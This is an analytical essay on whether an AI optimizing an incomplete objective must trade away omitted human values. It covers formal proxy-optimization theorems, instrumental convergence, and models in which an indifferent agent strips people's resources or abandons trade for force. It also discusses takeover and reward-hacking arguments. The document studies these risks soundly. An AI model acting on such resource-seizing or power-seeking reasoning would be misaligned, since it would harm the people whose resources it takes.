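# Whether the real world forces shared-resource tradeoffs between specified and omitted values

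## The argument and the resource assumption it rests on

One argument for expecting catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) starts from the fact that people value more things than anyone can write down. Any objective that a designer gives an AI system will therefore cover only part of what people value. According to the argument, a powerful enough system will destroy the rest, even without malice or malfunction, because it will move resources from whatever its objective omits to whatever the objective includes.

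The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known short version of the argument in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that a system optimizing a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, they may hate the result. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and wrote that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still quotes Russell to support the claim that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme.

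An extreme value can also be a high one. If maximizing a company's revenue happened to make its customers healthier, a system doing so might push their health to a high extreme, which would be harmless. The conclusion that unlisted things will be pushed as low as possible therefore requires a further premise, that they draw on the same limited resources as the listed things, so the system could put whatever they use up to other uses.

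Of the things people value, those that appear in the objective are specified goods, and the rest are omitted goods. The incomplete objective is a proxy, because the system optimizes it in place of everything people value.

### The model

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes the argument and makes the resource assumption explicit. Its running example is a platform that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include ad revenue and engagement quality in the objective and leave out diversity and well-being. The limited resources are users' attention and screen space. As the recommender improves its score on the objective, overall value rises, levels off and then falls.

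The general model describes the state of the world as a list s of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. Each attribute has a minimum value. Human utility, U(s), is continuous and increases whenever one attribute increases and the others stay the same. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C is also continuous and strictly increases in every attribute. C is like a bill minus a budget, since more of any attribute makes the bill larger and the bill can't exceed the budget. The feasible set consists of the states that satisfy this constraint and the minimum values.

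The AI system's proxy depends on fewer than L attributes and strictly increases in each of them. The system starts from the present state and changes the world continuously, always staying inside the feasible set. In the long run, it drives the proxy to the highest value the feasible set allows, or upwards without limit if there is no highest value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this last condition complete optimization. They assume nothing else about the system's route, speed or algorithm.

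In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two goods, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero. Total value is x + y, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Suppose the world starts at x = 3 and y = 3. Then 2ˣ + 2ʸ = 16, which is 4 below the limit, so both goods can rise together, to about 3.32 each. This gap is called slack. The constraint binds when the sum is exactly 20. The states where this happens form the Pareto frontier, the edge of the feasible set, where neither good can rise unless the other falls.

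Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 covers a system that maximizes x alone. If the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted good is at its lowest possible value in that state.

The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose the process settled on a state with y still above its floor. Because C strictly increases in every attribute, lowering y slightly would reduce C and leave room to increase x within the resource constraint. The new state would be feasible and score higher on the proxy because it contains more x, so the original state cannot have been the best one available.

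In Neth's example, the early exchanges reduce total value only slightly. Cutting beauty from 3.32 to 3 frees 2 units of budget and raises happiness from 3.32 to 3.58, so total value falls from 6.64 to 6.58. Later exchanges lose much more. Cutting beauty from 1 to 0 frees only one unit of budget and raises happiness from 4.17 to 4.25, so total value falls from 5.17 to 4.25. The system still makes this trade because beauty has no weight in the proxy, and the world ends with a total value of 4.25, compared with 6 at the start. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on general-purpose AI, makes the general claim that under optimization pressure, omitted features can lose any amount in exchange for an arbitrarily small gain in the proxy.

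### When the floor is a disaster

Theorem 1 does not show that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state may still be optimal, since people may care little about the omitted goods or the floors may be tolerable. Their Theorem 2 shows harm, given two conditions.

One condition is compactness. For any level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and have at least that much utility must be closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction eventually violates the constraint or lowers utility below that level. The condition fails in another of Neth's examples, where the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, total value is x + 2y and the system maximizes y. Each unit moved from x to y increases total value, without limit, so the system serves people perfectly even though it ignores x. Compactness tends to hold when each further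 unit of a good matters less than the one before, or takes more resources to produce.

The other condition is that an omitted good can fall low enough. Given compactness, for any level of utility, however low, there is some threshold such that if an omitted good can fall below it, complete optimization of the proxy takes utility below the chosen level. The proof reuses the exchange. Among the feasible states with at least the chosen level of utility, one has the highest proxy score. From there the system can lower the omitted good a little further and raise a specified one, which gives a higher proxy score. Every feasible state with that higher score has utility below the chosen level, because no state at or above that level scores so high. A system that optimizes the proxy completely must end up in such a state.

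Neth raises two objections to this theorem, and both seem right. First, the floors may not be low. If his two-good world starts at x = 2 and y = 2, maximizing happiness alone still raises total value from 4 to 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below zero. Second, compactness rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, even though proxies can plainly fail in worlds that have such a limit.

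He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted good is above its floor today and every feasible state with that good at its floor is worse than today. The condition holds at the starting point (3, 3) but not at (2, 2), and it is easy to believe about food or breathable air. Given Actual Balance, Theorem 1 alone shows that complete optimization of the proxy leaves people worse off than they are now. This change makes the argument more plausible, and it makes the argument depend almost entirely on the exchange step, which works only because of the properties of C.

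### What the model assumes about the world

C packs several claims about the world into one symbol. They can fail separately, so it helps to pull them apart.

In the model, all goods draw on one common budget, so the system can take resources from any omitted good and use them to increase some specified good. This is plausible for a recommender, which can replace an unusual video with a lucrative one in the same slot on the screen. If two goods drew on separate budgets, cutting one would not free resources for the other.

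The argument also assumes that increasing any good always uses some of the shared budget, whatever the good's current level and the state of the world. This rules out goods that offset their own resource use by reducing what another good requires, as health might if healthier workers produced more. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to the paper under an earlier title, motivates the constraint with the weaker claim that physical limits may stop all attributes from rising together indefinitely. The mathematics requires a stronger assumption, because a world can be finite overall and still contain many goods that can increase over a wide range without taking resources from one another.

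How well the model fits a good depends largely on whether the resources behind it are rival. A rival resource becomes unavailable to others when one party uses it, like a plot of land or an hour of someone's day. The formula for a vaccine is non-rival, because a second country can use it without taking it from the first. The model therefore fits well for goods that depend mainly on land and hours and much less well for goods that depend mainly on knowledge, although even knowledge needs people and machines to put it to use.

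The feasible set is also fixed. Because C does not change over time, the system can move within the set but never enlarge it, whereas real-world inventions do enlarge it. A defender of the model can reply that C should represent the final limits of physics, with every future invention already counted, which makes the set fixed by definition. But the present state is then very far from the frontier, and the theorem describes the end of an extremely long process.

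Finally, the model requires an optimizer strong enough to reach the limit, meaning one that can find and carry out nearly the best available plan for its objective and so use up any slack. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) describes Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result as holding "at the optimal utilisation of resources". Before the limit, the model allows plenty of shared improvement, such as the move from 3 to 3.32 in both goods. It gives no estimate of how long that phase lasts, and Neth points out that nobody can say anything about speed without further assumptions about the path.

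Wang and Huang (2026) make the budget an explicit axiom in a more recent model, presented in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Their agent divides a finite amount of effort among many dimensions of quality, only some of which its evaluators check. They conclude that the agent will put less effort into the unchecked dimensions than the best possible division would. This outcome is less severe than the one in Theorem 1. Because the agent keeps some weight on what its designer really wants, the unchecked dimensions may get less than they should without falling to the minimum. Wang and Huang defend the finite budget by noting that all inference, the running of a trained model, uses finite computation, and they think no alignment researcher should deny the axiom. Their defense is hard to dispute for one agent's effort on one task, but it doesn't establish that clean air,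 friendship and advertising revenue all compete for a single pool of resources.

Rejecting the resource premise would not refute every argument for catastrophe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a result that involves no shared budget. The danger comes instead from how little information about human preferences an objective contains. They consider it unclear whether earlier scenarios, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, are easy to avoid.

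*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case of the same sort. Two trains approach a junction with two switches, which allow four settings. A proxy agrees with human judgement on three of them but gives its highest score to the fourth, in which the trains collide. Optimizing that proxy causes a crash, though no resource has moved from one good to another. The resource premise matters for a narrower prediction, that a system will sharply reduce omitted goods because they take up resources it can use elsewhere.

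The disagreement is over whether the world fits the theorem, not over the theorem itself. Kovarik and his co-authors ask that anyone who uses a model to evaluate arguments about extinction choose it because it describes its subject reasonably accurately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell build unavoidable tradeoffs into C, so their result is not evidence that real tradeoffs are unavoidable. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, and people who have looked for it hold three views. Some think competition for resources is the default, since almost anything people value is made of, or depends on, matter and energy that an optimizer could use for something else. Others think gains can usually be shared, because trade and invention keep making it possible to have more of several goods at once. A third group thinks tradeoffs bind only when optimization is strong enough to use up the slack, so goods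 that increase together under a weak optimizer can conflict under a strong one.

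## The view that competition for resources is the default

Anyone who holds that competition is the default has to explain why goods with no obvious shared input, such as a wheat field and a game of chess, would compete. The usual answer is that both depend on matter, space and energy.

### Why almost any goal calls for resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", which he defined as tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted. One is a drive to acquire resources. In a talk on the paper, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he named the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), and said that having more of them helps with almost any goal.

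Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that the robot needs computers to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Nothing in its objective counts against doing so. When others already hold the resources, Omohundro expects such a system to get them by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. He also expects it to look for new ways to use what it has, such as fusion power, which people might welcome.

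Omohundro adds a rule for using resources efficiently, the resource balance principle. A system should shift resources among its parts until one more unit would add the same utility in each. He states the rule for a system's own hardware, memory and computations, but applying it to the outside world gives the exchange step in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that some means improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an agent that wants to count the grains of sand on an island and one that wants to calculate digits of pi could both benefit from more computers.

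Bostrom argues that the value of a resource depends on the technology its owner has. A medieval farmer could do little with a wheat field except grow crops, whereas a modern owner can cover it with solar panels and use the power to run a chess program. Bostrom expects mature technology to make matter, space and energy useful for almost any goal. If he is right, better technology creates competition between goods that did not compete before.

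Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with no rivals would still have uses for more resources, such as faster computation, backup systems and stronger defenses, even if it lacked the desire for status that often leads people to accumulate wealth. Expansion would also become much easier once an agent could build a spacecraft that copies itself. A single successful launch could gradually bring in much of the observable universe, so even slight gains might justify the launch. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use the extra resources to plan better and guard that planet better. In another of Bostrom's examples, an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could make them and then spend extra resources repeatedly checking the count, though each check would be worth less than the one before.

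That last case requires acquiring resources to have almost no downside. Even a small downside, or a small preference for leaving things alone, would outweigh the benefit of a hundredth recount. Bostrom states this condition himself, and adds that agents without easy ways of acquiring resources, or with rivals of similar power, may not find expansion worthwhile. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the mathematical version, which is that adding options to a decision can't lower the best achievable score if the old options keep their values and obtaining the new ones has no downside. In practice, acquiring resources takes time and can provoke a response. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds the formal support for acquiring resources "a bit more tenuous" than for acquiring information, because few resources help with literally any goal. *Instrumental convergence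 and power-seeking* (2026) points out that related formal work gives little argument for the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources.

### A model of regions and resources

The fullest attempt to turn these arguments into mathematics is *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016). It came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to show exactly which assumptions lead an agent to take resources, and which lead it to trade or to leave a place alone. They did not intend the results to be surprising.

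Their model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region and divides a pool of resources among the regions. A region's share determines which actions are possible there. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. The agent scores each region's final state, adds up the scores, and always follows a plan with the highest possible total.

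A resource can be energy, matter, a machine or a technique. The agent can't assign the same resource to two regions in the same time step, so the model treats every resource, including knowledge, as rival unless the modeler supplies extra copies.

The agent is indifferent to a region if it scores every state of the region the same. If people live there, the condition of everything they value in the region is an omitted good. The region can then be useful to the agent only as a source of resources for other regions.

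Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if every step returns at least the resources that went into it and some step yields new ones. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with. Their example of a cheap lunch is solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as went into making them. But the formal definition rules out even a temporary loss at any step, so the panels qualify only if a single time step is long enough for them to generate that much energy.

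Theorem 1 is about an agent that is indifferent to a region. It shows only that if one of the agent's optimal plans leaves enough resources idle for a cheap lunch there, then some optimal plan extracts new resources from the region. The extra resources can't lower the agent's score, but they may be useless to it, in which case leaving the region alone would be just as good.

Theorem 2 adds the assumption that the resources are useful. Let u be the best score the agent can reach outside the region without taking anything from it. Suppose a cheap lunch in the region would supply the resources for some plan elsewhere that scores more than u, and that the two never need the same resources at the same time. Then every optimal plan extracts new resources from the region at least once. The agent is indifferent to the region, so the region's score is constant. A plan that extracts nothing there scores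 at most u plus that constant. The cheap lunch and the plan it supplies together score more, so a plan that extracts nothing can't be optimal.

Theorem 2 needs a weaker premise than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, in which every good always uses part of a shared budget. It requires only that the region contain something the agent can extract without a net loss and use elsewhere, which one could investigate for a real place. Its conclusion is also weaker, since it guarantees one extraction but does not show that the agent strips the region bare or that the extraction hurts anyone who lives there. An agent that collected only the sunlight falling on an empty desert would satisfy the theorem.

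Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares about the region, but too little to leave its resources alone. Every optimal plan still extracts resources from the region if the extra score they make possible elsewhere is larger than the difference between the scores the agent gives to the region's best and worst possible states. For example, an agent might be able to score 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 103 with them. If the region's condition can change the agent's total score by at most 2, the agent takes the resources. If the condition could change the total by 5, the theorem does not determine the outcome. The agent might protect the region, or it might find a way to take resources without doing much damage to what it values there.

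### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy universe in which every region is a row of m bits. Each bit is a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn one 0 or 1 in a region, which yields a unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Its score is a weighted sum of the number of 1s in each region, with weights of zero or more.

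Suppose people occupy a region of four bits with weight zero, and the rest of the universe is one region with a positive weight, containing four 0s. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, it has to burn two of the 0s to flip the other two, and it ends with two 1s. If it burns the people's four bits instead, it has enough energy to flip all four 0s. The agent burns the people's bits because doing so doubles its score.

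The general result requires the other regions to contain at least m 0s at the start. Every optimal plan then burns all or all but one of the bits in the zero-weight region. Suppose a plan leaves two of these bits unburned. If a 0 remains anywhere else, the agent can burn one leftover bit and use the energy to flip that 0, which raises its score. If no 0 remains elsewhere, the agent must have burned some bit outside the zero-weight region, because the bits it burned inside supplied too little energy to flip m 0s. It could have burned one of the two leftover bits instead and, if necessary, used the other to set the spared bit to 1. That also raises its score, so the plan was not optimal in either case.

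Giving the people's region a positive weight does not protect it. The region ends up as 1s and Xs with at most one 0, since an agent with two 0s could burn one to flip the other. If the people valued a particular pattern of 0s and 1s, the agent would overwrite it with 1s as far as it could, and at a low weight it might also burn most of the region.

Whether the agent burns a bit also depends on what other fuel is available. Suppose there is a 1 in a region with a low weight and a 0 in a region with a high weight. With no other bits around, the agent burns the 1 to flip the 0. If there is another 0 in a region with a weight between the two, the agent burns that 0 instead of the 1. Abundant fuel can therefore protect something the agent values slightly, but it doesn't protect a region with weight zero as long as the agent has 0s left to flip.

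At positive weight, competition for fuel is only part of the problem, because the agent also has its own plans for the people's bits. The losses at both weights depend on the rules of the example. Any bit can power a change anywhere, each flip always takes one unit of energy, and no invention ever improves that rate. These rules recreate the earlier model's single, fixed budget, with every resource rival. The Bit Universe shows what follows if the world is like that, but the other two views dispute that it is.

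### The replies on abundance and trade

The physicist Frank Tipler claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an agent can take resources from both the asteroid belt and Earth, so having more energy elsewhere wouldn't be enough to protect humanity. An indifferent agent would spare the Earth only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded. They think this is unlikely, because people already gain a surplus from the land easily.

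They cite about 10⁷ joules (roughly 3 kilowatt-hours) of sunlight per square meter of land per day, and about 10⁸ joules (roughly 28 kilowatt-hours) of chemical energy in the living matter on an average square meter. The living matter therefore holds about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, and an agent can burn it only once. Over any period much longer than that, the land and the sunlight falling on it are worth more to the agent than the forests and animals.

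The reply defeats an argument that rests only on there being more resources elsewhere. But whether stripping the Earth is worthwhile also depends on what else the agent could do with the same machines. Theorem 2 accounts for this by requiring that the "cheap lunch" use only resources that the rest of the plan leaves idle. An agent short of machines might therefore start with richer sites, so abundance elsewhere could delay the agent from taking Earth's resources without preventing it.

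J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser had argued that trade and cooperation are also useful for almost any goal, so powerful AI systems would have reason to behave ethically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept the premise. In their model, an agent trades with people whenever trade is the best way to get resources from the region where they live. They think it is reasonable to expect this while the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. If the agent could get far more by other means, such as covering the land with robotic laboratories that people could not stop, it would do that instead.

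In a later essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. The comparison shows that a trading relationship can end when one side finds a substitute, but it gives no reason to expect this to happen early.

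### What the model leaves out

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the model is very simple. It assumes that the agent finds an exactly optimal plan, which they say is tantamount to assuming that it is more or less omniscient. Practical systems rely on approximations, and the model can't be used to predict when such a system would begin to seize resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares still expect a sufficiently powerful approximate maximizer to strip a region of its resources if it could work out how. Experiments are needed to determine whether present systems show any such tendency.

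The regions are also independent, in that an action in one region affects another only through the agent's pool of resources. The model may understate the danger in this respect, because real effects such as smoke and waste heat spread, so an agent could ruin a place without taking anything from it.

The agent is outside the universe it acts on, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest letting certain states of a region permanently remove the agent's ability to act, but they call such fixes somewhat ad hoc.

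The model also represents other agents crudely. People who might bargain, resist or retaliate appear only as features of a region, and the model assumes that the agent can predict how they will respond. This is a serious gap in the reply to Hall and Waser, whose argument is about dealings between agents. The model shows that an agent would abandon trade if it could gain more by force, but whether it could depends largely on what the other side does.

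### Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, restated the view for a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and on its companion site. They expect AI to cause harm through indifference rather than malice. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025), they compare this to how people treat orangutans. Most people wish the animals well, yet people destroy their habitat because they want the land. The companion site makes the same point about chimpanzees and uses it against the argument from abundance, since people who have plenty of land elsewhere can still take the chimpanzees' land as well.

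Yudkowsky and Soares give more attention than the 2016 paper to the possibility that an AI would have enough resources. A preference is satiable if resources beyond some amount do little or nothing more to satisfy it. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they give the example of oxygen, which people fight for when they are short of it and otherwise ignore. An AI might have many satiable preferences, but a single insatiable one would give it a use for all the remaining resources. So would a goal that it could never be completely certain of having achieved, or an object that it wanted to defend forever. They argue that the more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them has no limit.

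This is a good argument that such a system would always have some use for more resources. It does not follow that the system would take everything, because another preference could outweigh that use in a particular place. An AI with one insatiable goal and a firm preference for leaving the Earth alone might take only the rest of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares think it very unlikely that an AI would care about people in the right way. They add that even an AI content with a few solar systems would start on Earth, and that the most direct way to reach them might leave the planet uninhabitable.

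They concede that leaving people alone "wouldn't be that expensive" for the AI, but it would still use some resources, so the AI would need some reason to do it. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about sunlight in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*.

How strong a reason an AI would need to spare humanity depends on how many resources it would give up by doing so. In a comment on Soares's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. If the AI's score rose roughly in proportion to its resources, Theorem 3 would not apply to an AI with even a very slight concern for people. Soares replied that he thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. He expects it would act on that concern by building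 an optimized facsimile of humanity, much as the agent in the Bit Universe fills a region it values with 1s.

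## The view that gains can be shared

Many everyday improvements seem to take nothing from anyone, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model appears to leave them out. A commenter raised this objection under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas's 2023 post about the risks of optimizing a flawed measurement. The commenter accepted that on the Pareto frontier one good can rise only if another falls. But the model also assumes that increasing any good uses some of the budget. The commenter took this to mean that gains can never be shared, which they called "clearly untrue in the real-world", and so found the result about omitted goods unsurprising and perhaps misleading.

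Another reader replied that the assumption is almost always correct, because even ordinary computation uses some minimum amount of energy, so every improvement uses some resources. The commenter answered with the example of someone who sleeps on the floor every night for no particular reason and is tired and miserable all day. If that person starts sleeping in their bed, their life gets better and nothing that anyone cares about gets worse. More efficient designs can have the same effect, as can negotiations that prevent a war. The commenter conceded that one could defend the assumption, perhaps by pointing out that an unused bed lasts longer, but doubted that people reading the paper have this in mind.

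The other reader then agreed that saying every improvement uses some resources is very different from saying no improvement can be shared. Under the first claim, people can still trade to their mutual benefit as long as the benefits are large enough, but under the second they can't.

### What the model permits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make only the weaker claim. In their model, one good can rise without taking anything from another as long as C stays below the limit. In Neth's example, where 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20, suppose x and y are the welfare of two countries. A war might hold both at 1, which uses 4 of the 20 units, and a peace treaty might raise both to 3, which uses 16. The model allows the treaty because the world starts with enough slack. The objection therefore overstates what the model rules out.

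The bed example does point to a real weakness in the model, which rules out goods that help produce one another. If cutting someone's sleep lowers their output, the cut frees nothing for the system to use elsewhere, so the exchange step fails for that pair of goods.

A proxy optimizer may not produce a shared gain even where the model allows one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a better-behaved system, which they call efficient. It moves to a new state only if no other feasible state would score at least as well on the proxy while changing some good less and no good more. Such a system never raises an omitted good, because undoing the increase would leave the proxy score the same. While the constraint has slack, the system also never lowers an omitted good, because it could undo part of the cut without violating the constraint.

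In Neth's original example, an efficient system that starts with happiness and beauty both at 3 and maximizes happiness would raise happiness to about 3.58 while beauty stayed at 3, and only then start cutting beauty. All of the gain available without a tradeoff goes to happiness, the specified good. If a person's rest were an omitted good, the system would not improve it unless their being rested helped with something in its objective.

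### Ideas that many people can use at once

The model's fixed feasible set is a bigger problem than its treatment of slack. In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), the economist Paul Romer attributed economic growth to new technology, which firms develop because they expect to profit from it. He described technology, such as chip designs and metallurgical formulas, as non-rival.

VoxEU's *New ideas about new ideas*, an article on Romer's work, explains why this matters with the example of a computer factory. To double production, a firm can build an identical factory across the street, with the same number of workers and the same materials, but it doesn't have to invent the computer again. Output is A × F(X), where X is the rival inputs, such as workers and land, and A measures the ideas available for using them. Doubling X doubles output, and doubling A as well quadruples it. Doubling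 A alone doubles output with the same workers and land.

A better method can also serve many goods at once. A way of saving electricity helps hospitals, concert halls and advertising platforms. Suppose an invention halves the resources that each good uses in Neth's example, which is equivalent to raising the limit from 20 to 40. The best equal split then rises from about 3.32 of each good to 4.32. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model leaves out this kind of shared gain, because in it only one region can use a technique at a time.

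But the invention doesn't lead the optimizer to share the gains. With the limit at 40, a system that maximizes happiness alone ends with beauty at zero and happiness at about 5.29, which is less than the starting total of 6. If the limit rises to 80, happiness reaches about 6.30, which leaves people slightly better off than at the start, though an equal split would give a total of about 10.64. Enough growth can therefore make up for the loss of an omitted good, but only if more of something else can replace it, and nothing can replace breathable air.

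Non-rival ideas don't automatically benefit everyone, either. Romer calls technology "partially excludable", meaning its owner can partly prevent others from using it, for instance through patents or secrecy. An AI system could likewise keep its discoveries to itself. Ideas also can't expand the feasible set forever. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that a given amount of matter can support only so much computation, and only so much matter can be collected around one star.

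### Drexler's argument from abundance

Those limits are a long way off. The engineer Eric Drexler puts the power available in the solar system at 10²⁶ watts, trillions of times what humanity uses now. He expects AI to automate research and development, including research on AI itself, and then to expand production enormously. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk that he developed into a 2024 essay of the same name, he argued that the prospect of such growth could give rivals a reason to cooperate. A "Paretotopian" outcome is one in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost no one is worse off.

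Drexler considers two parties who divide a stock of resources. If the stock is fixed, whatever one gains the other loses. He then compares 50% growth with growth by a factor of 1,000, and an equal split with a 90/10 split. For illustration, he assumes that utility is the logarithm of resources, so every doubling is worth the same. The table shows the changes in utility, using natural logarithms, if each party starts with half.

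| Total resources afterwards | Equal split: each party | 90/10 split: larger party | 90/10 split: smaller party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | +0.59 | −1.61 |
| 1.5 times as large | +0.41 | +0.99 | −1.20 |
| 1,000 times as large | +6.91 | +7.50 | +5.30 |

Taking 90% instead of 50% always adds ln 1.8, or about 0.59. With 50% growth, that extra 0.59 is more than the 0.41 each party gains from an equal split, and taking it leaves the other party much worse off than before. With thousandfold growth, the extra 0.59 is less than a tenth of the gain from an equal split, and even the party left with 10% has 200 times what it started with.

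A party that was sure of success would still take the 90%, since 7.50 is more than 6.91. But the extra share is worth less risk when growth is larger, and Drexler argues that "greed brings risk" because others will resist. Suppose a failed attempt leaves the greedy party with what it had at the start. The attempt is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 41% with 50% growth, or about 92% with thousandfold growth. If failure means a destructive war, the chance has to be higher still. Drexler concludes that each party does best to aim for a split that the others will consider reasonably fair.

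In a note to the essay, Drexler admits logarithmic utility doesn't quite capture his point. It values a doubling equally at any level of wealth, but he thinks most people with $100,000 a year would care far more about getting $200,000 than about whether a windfall was $100 million or $200 million. If so, the case for sharing is stronger than the table suggests. But that case depends on people judging the whole expansion from their current position, in what is effectively one decision. He says a series of smaller decisions would be different.

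This restricts the argument a good deal, since it works best for a sudden expansion that everyone can see coming. At 3.5% a year, which Drexler gives as the usual rate of global growth, the economy takes about 12 years to grow by 50% and about 200 years to grow a thousandfold. Over those 200 years, parties that renegotiated every 12 years would face the temptation in the table's middle row about 17 times and never face the choice in the bottom row.

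### An agent with no reason to share

The parties Drexler describes gain less and less from additional resources, and they fear conflict. An AI system might differ in both respects.

Suppose the agent's utility is linear in resources, so that the billionth unit is worth as much as the first. With 50% growth and the same assumptions about failure, trying to take 90% of the resources is worthwhile if the chance of success exceeds 29%. With thousandfold growth the threshold is just under 56%, and further growth hardly raises it. Abundance makes such an agent somewhat more cautious, but it would still make the attempt if its chance of success were only slightly better than even.

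Diminishing returns don't protect the omitted values if nobody can resist the agent. Theorem 1 holds for any proxy that strictly increases in the specified goods, including a logarithm. The agent may gain almost nothing from another unit of resources, but it will still take the unit if doing so has no downside. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, Yudkowsky writes that gains from trade didn't ensure Native Americans kept their land when Europeans arrived.

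In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of his Effective Altruism Forum posts, Barnett thinks there will probably never be a single AI strong enough to overthrow existing governments by surprise. He expects AI systems with their own goals to seek legal rights, get jobs and trade their labor for property. He thinks the world is not zero-sum, so these systems may well leave humans better off overall.

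*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* questions the assumption that AI systems' preferences are insatiable. Some of the unintended preferences that AI systems develop, such as certain forms of reward-seeking, may take few resources to satisfy, and refusing to satisfy them can needlessly turn a cooperative relationship into a hostile one. Satisfying them could work for a system whose unintended preferences are all of this kind. But as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, a system with even one insatiable preference would still have a motive to take more.

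Drexler's argument also concerns parties, whereas the theorem concerns goods. Neth offers a way to connect the two by imagining each good as an agent bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The omitted goods are then the agents whose concerns the proxy doesn't represent. But an omitted good such as a coral reef can't threaten to fight over too small a share, as a country can. A fair deal between countries protects the reef only if one of them wants it protected and has enough bargaining power to insist. Abundance helps because a rich country gives up less of the other things it wants when it insists on protecting the reef.

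Drexler acknowledges some limits to his argument. One is positional goods, whose value depends on having more than other people. Growth can't move everyone up the ranking, although he thinks it can make a low rank much easier to bear. In the talk, he imagined a future in which billionaires build starships and the global poor "only have orbital spacecraft."

Drexler is less optimistic about the desire for power over others, which he says "remains problematic". If a party cares only about its share of the total, growth doesn't change its incentive to take 90%. People also have a practical reason to worry about a rival's share, since rivals tend to use their resources at other people's expense. Drexler believes that purely defensive systems could keep a poorer party safe from a much richer one, but he doesn't give the details in the essay and says the subject needs more investigation. The argument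 depends heavily on those defenses, because without them a party with 90% of the resources could take the other 10%.

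## The view that tradeoffs bind only for strong optimizers

The two views so far may describe different stages of one process, in which specified and omitted values can improve together until an optimizer uses up the world's slack, and compete after that. On this view, an incomplete objective does damage only if the optimizer is strong enough to reach the later stage.

### Reaching the frontier and sliding along it

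Justin Shovelain's *Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier* (2020) gives a simple picture of such a process. In any state of the world, people know of some possible changes. Far from the Pareto frontier, many of these changes serve several goals at once. Such changes become rarer near the frontier, and none remain once it is reached. The world therefore tends to improve in every respect until it reaches the frontier, and then moves along it, trading some goals against others. Shovelain compares this to a good job negotiation, in which the two sides first look for terms that suit them both and then argue about salary.

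He applies the picture to humanity's values on one axis and competitiveness on the other, meaning success in war, politics, persuasion and profit-making. He expects both to rise at first, and then competitiveness to rise at the expense of values. One commenter, Ozzie Gooen, asked why the movement should favor competitiveness. The picture alone doesn't explain this, since a point on the frontier can move either way. Another commenter, branperr, suggested that profit is easier to optimize than value. For a system with a fixed proxy, the direction is clear, because only movement toward the specified goods raises its score.

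A third commenter, toonalfrink, doubted that the world ever reaches the frontier. People may push back and forth between x and y when they could all gain by working on some neglected z. Shovelain replied that people rarely consider every dimension at once, so they can get stuck in practice even when a way out exists.

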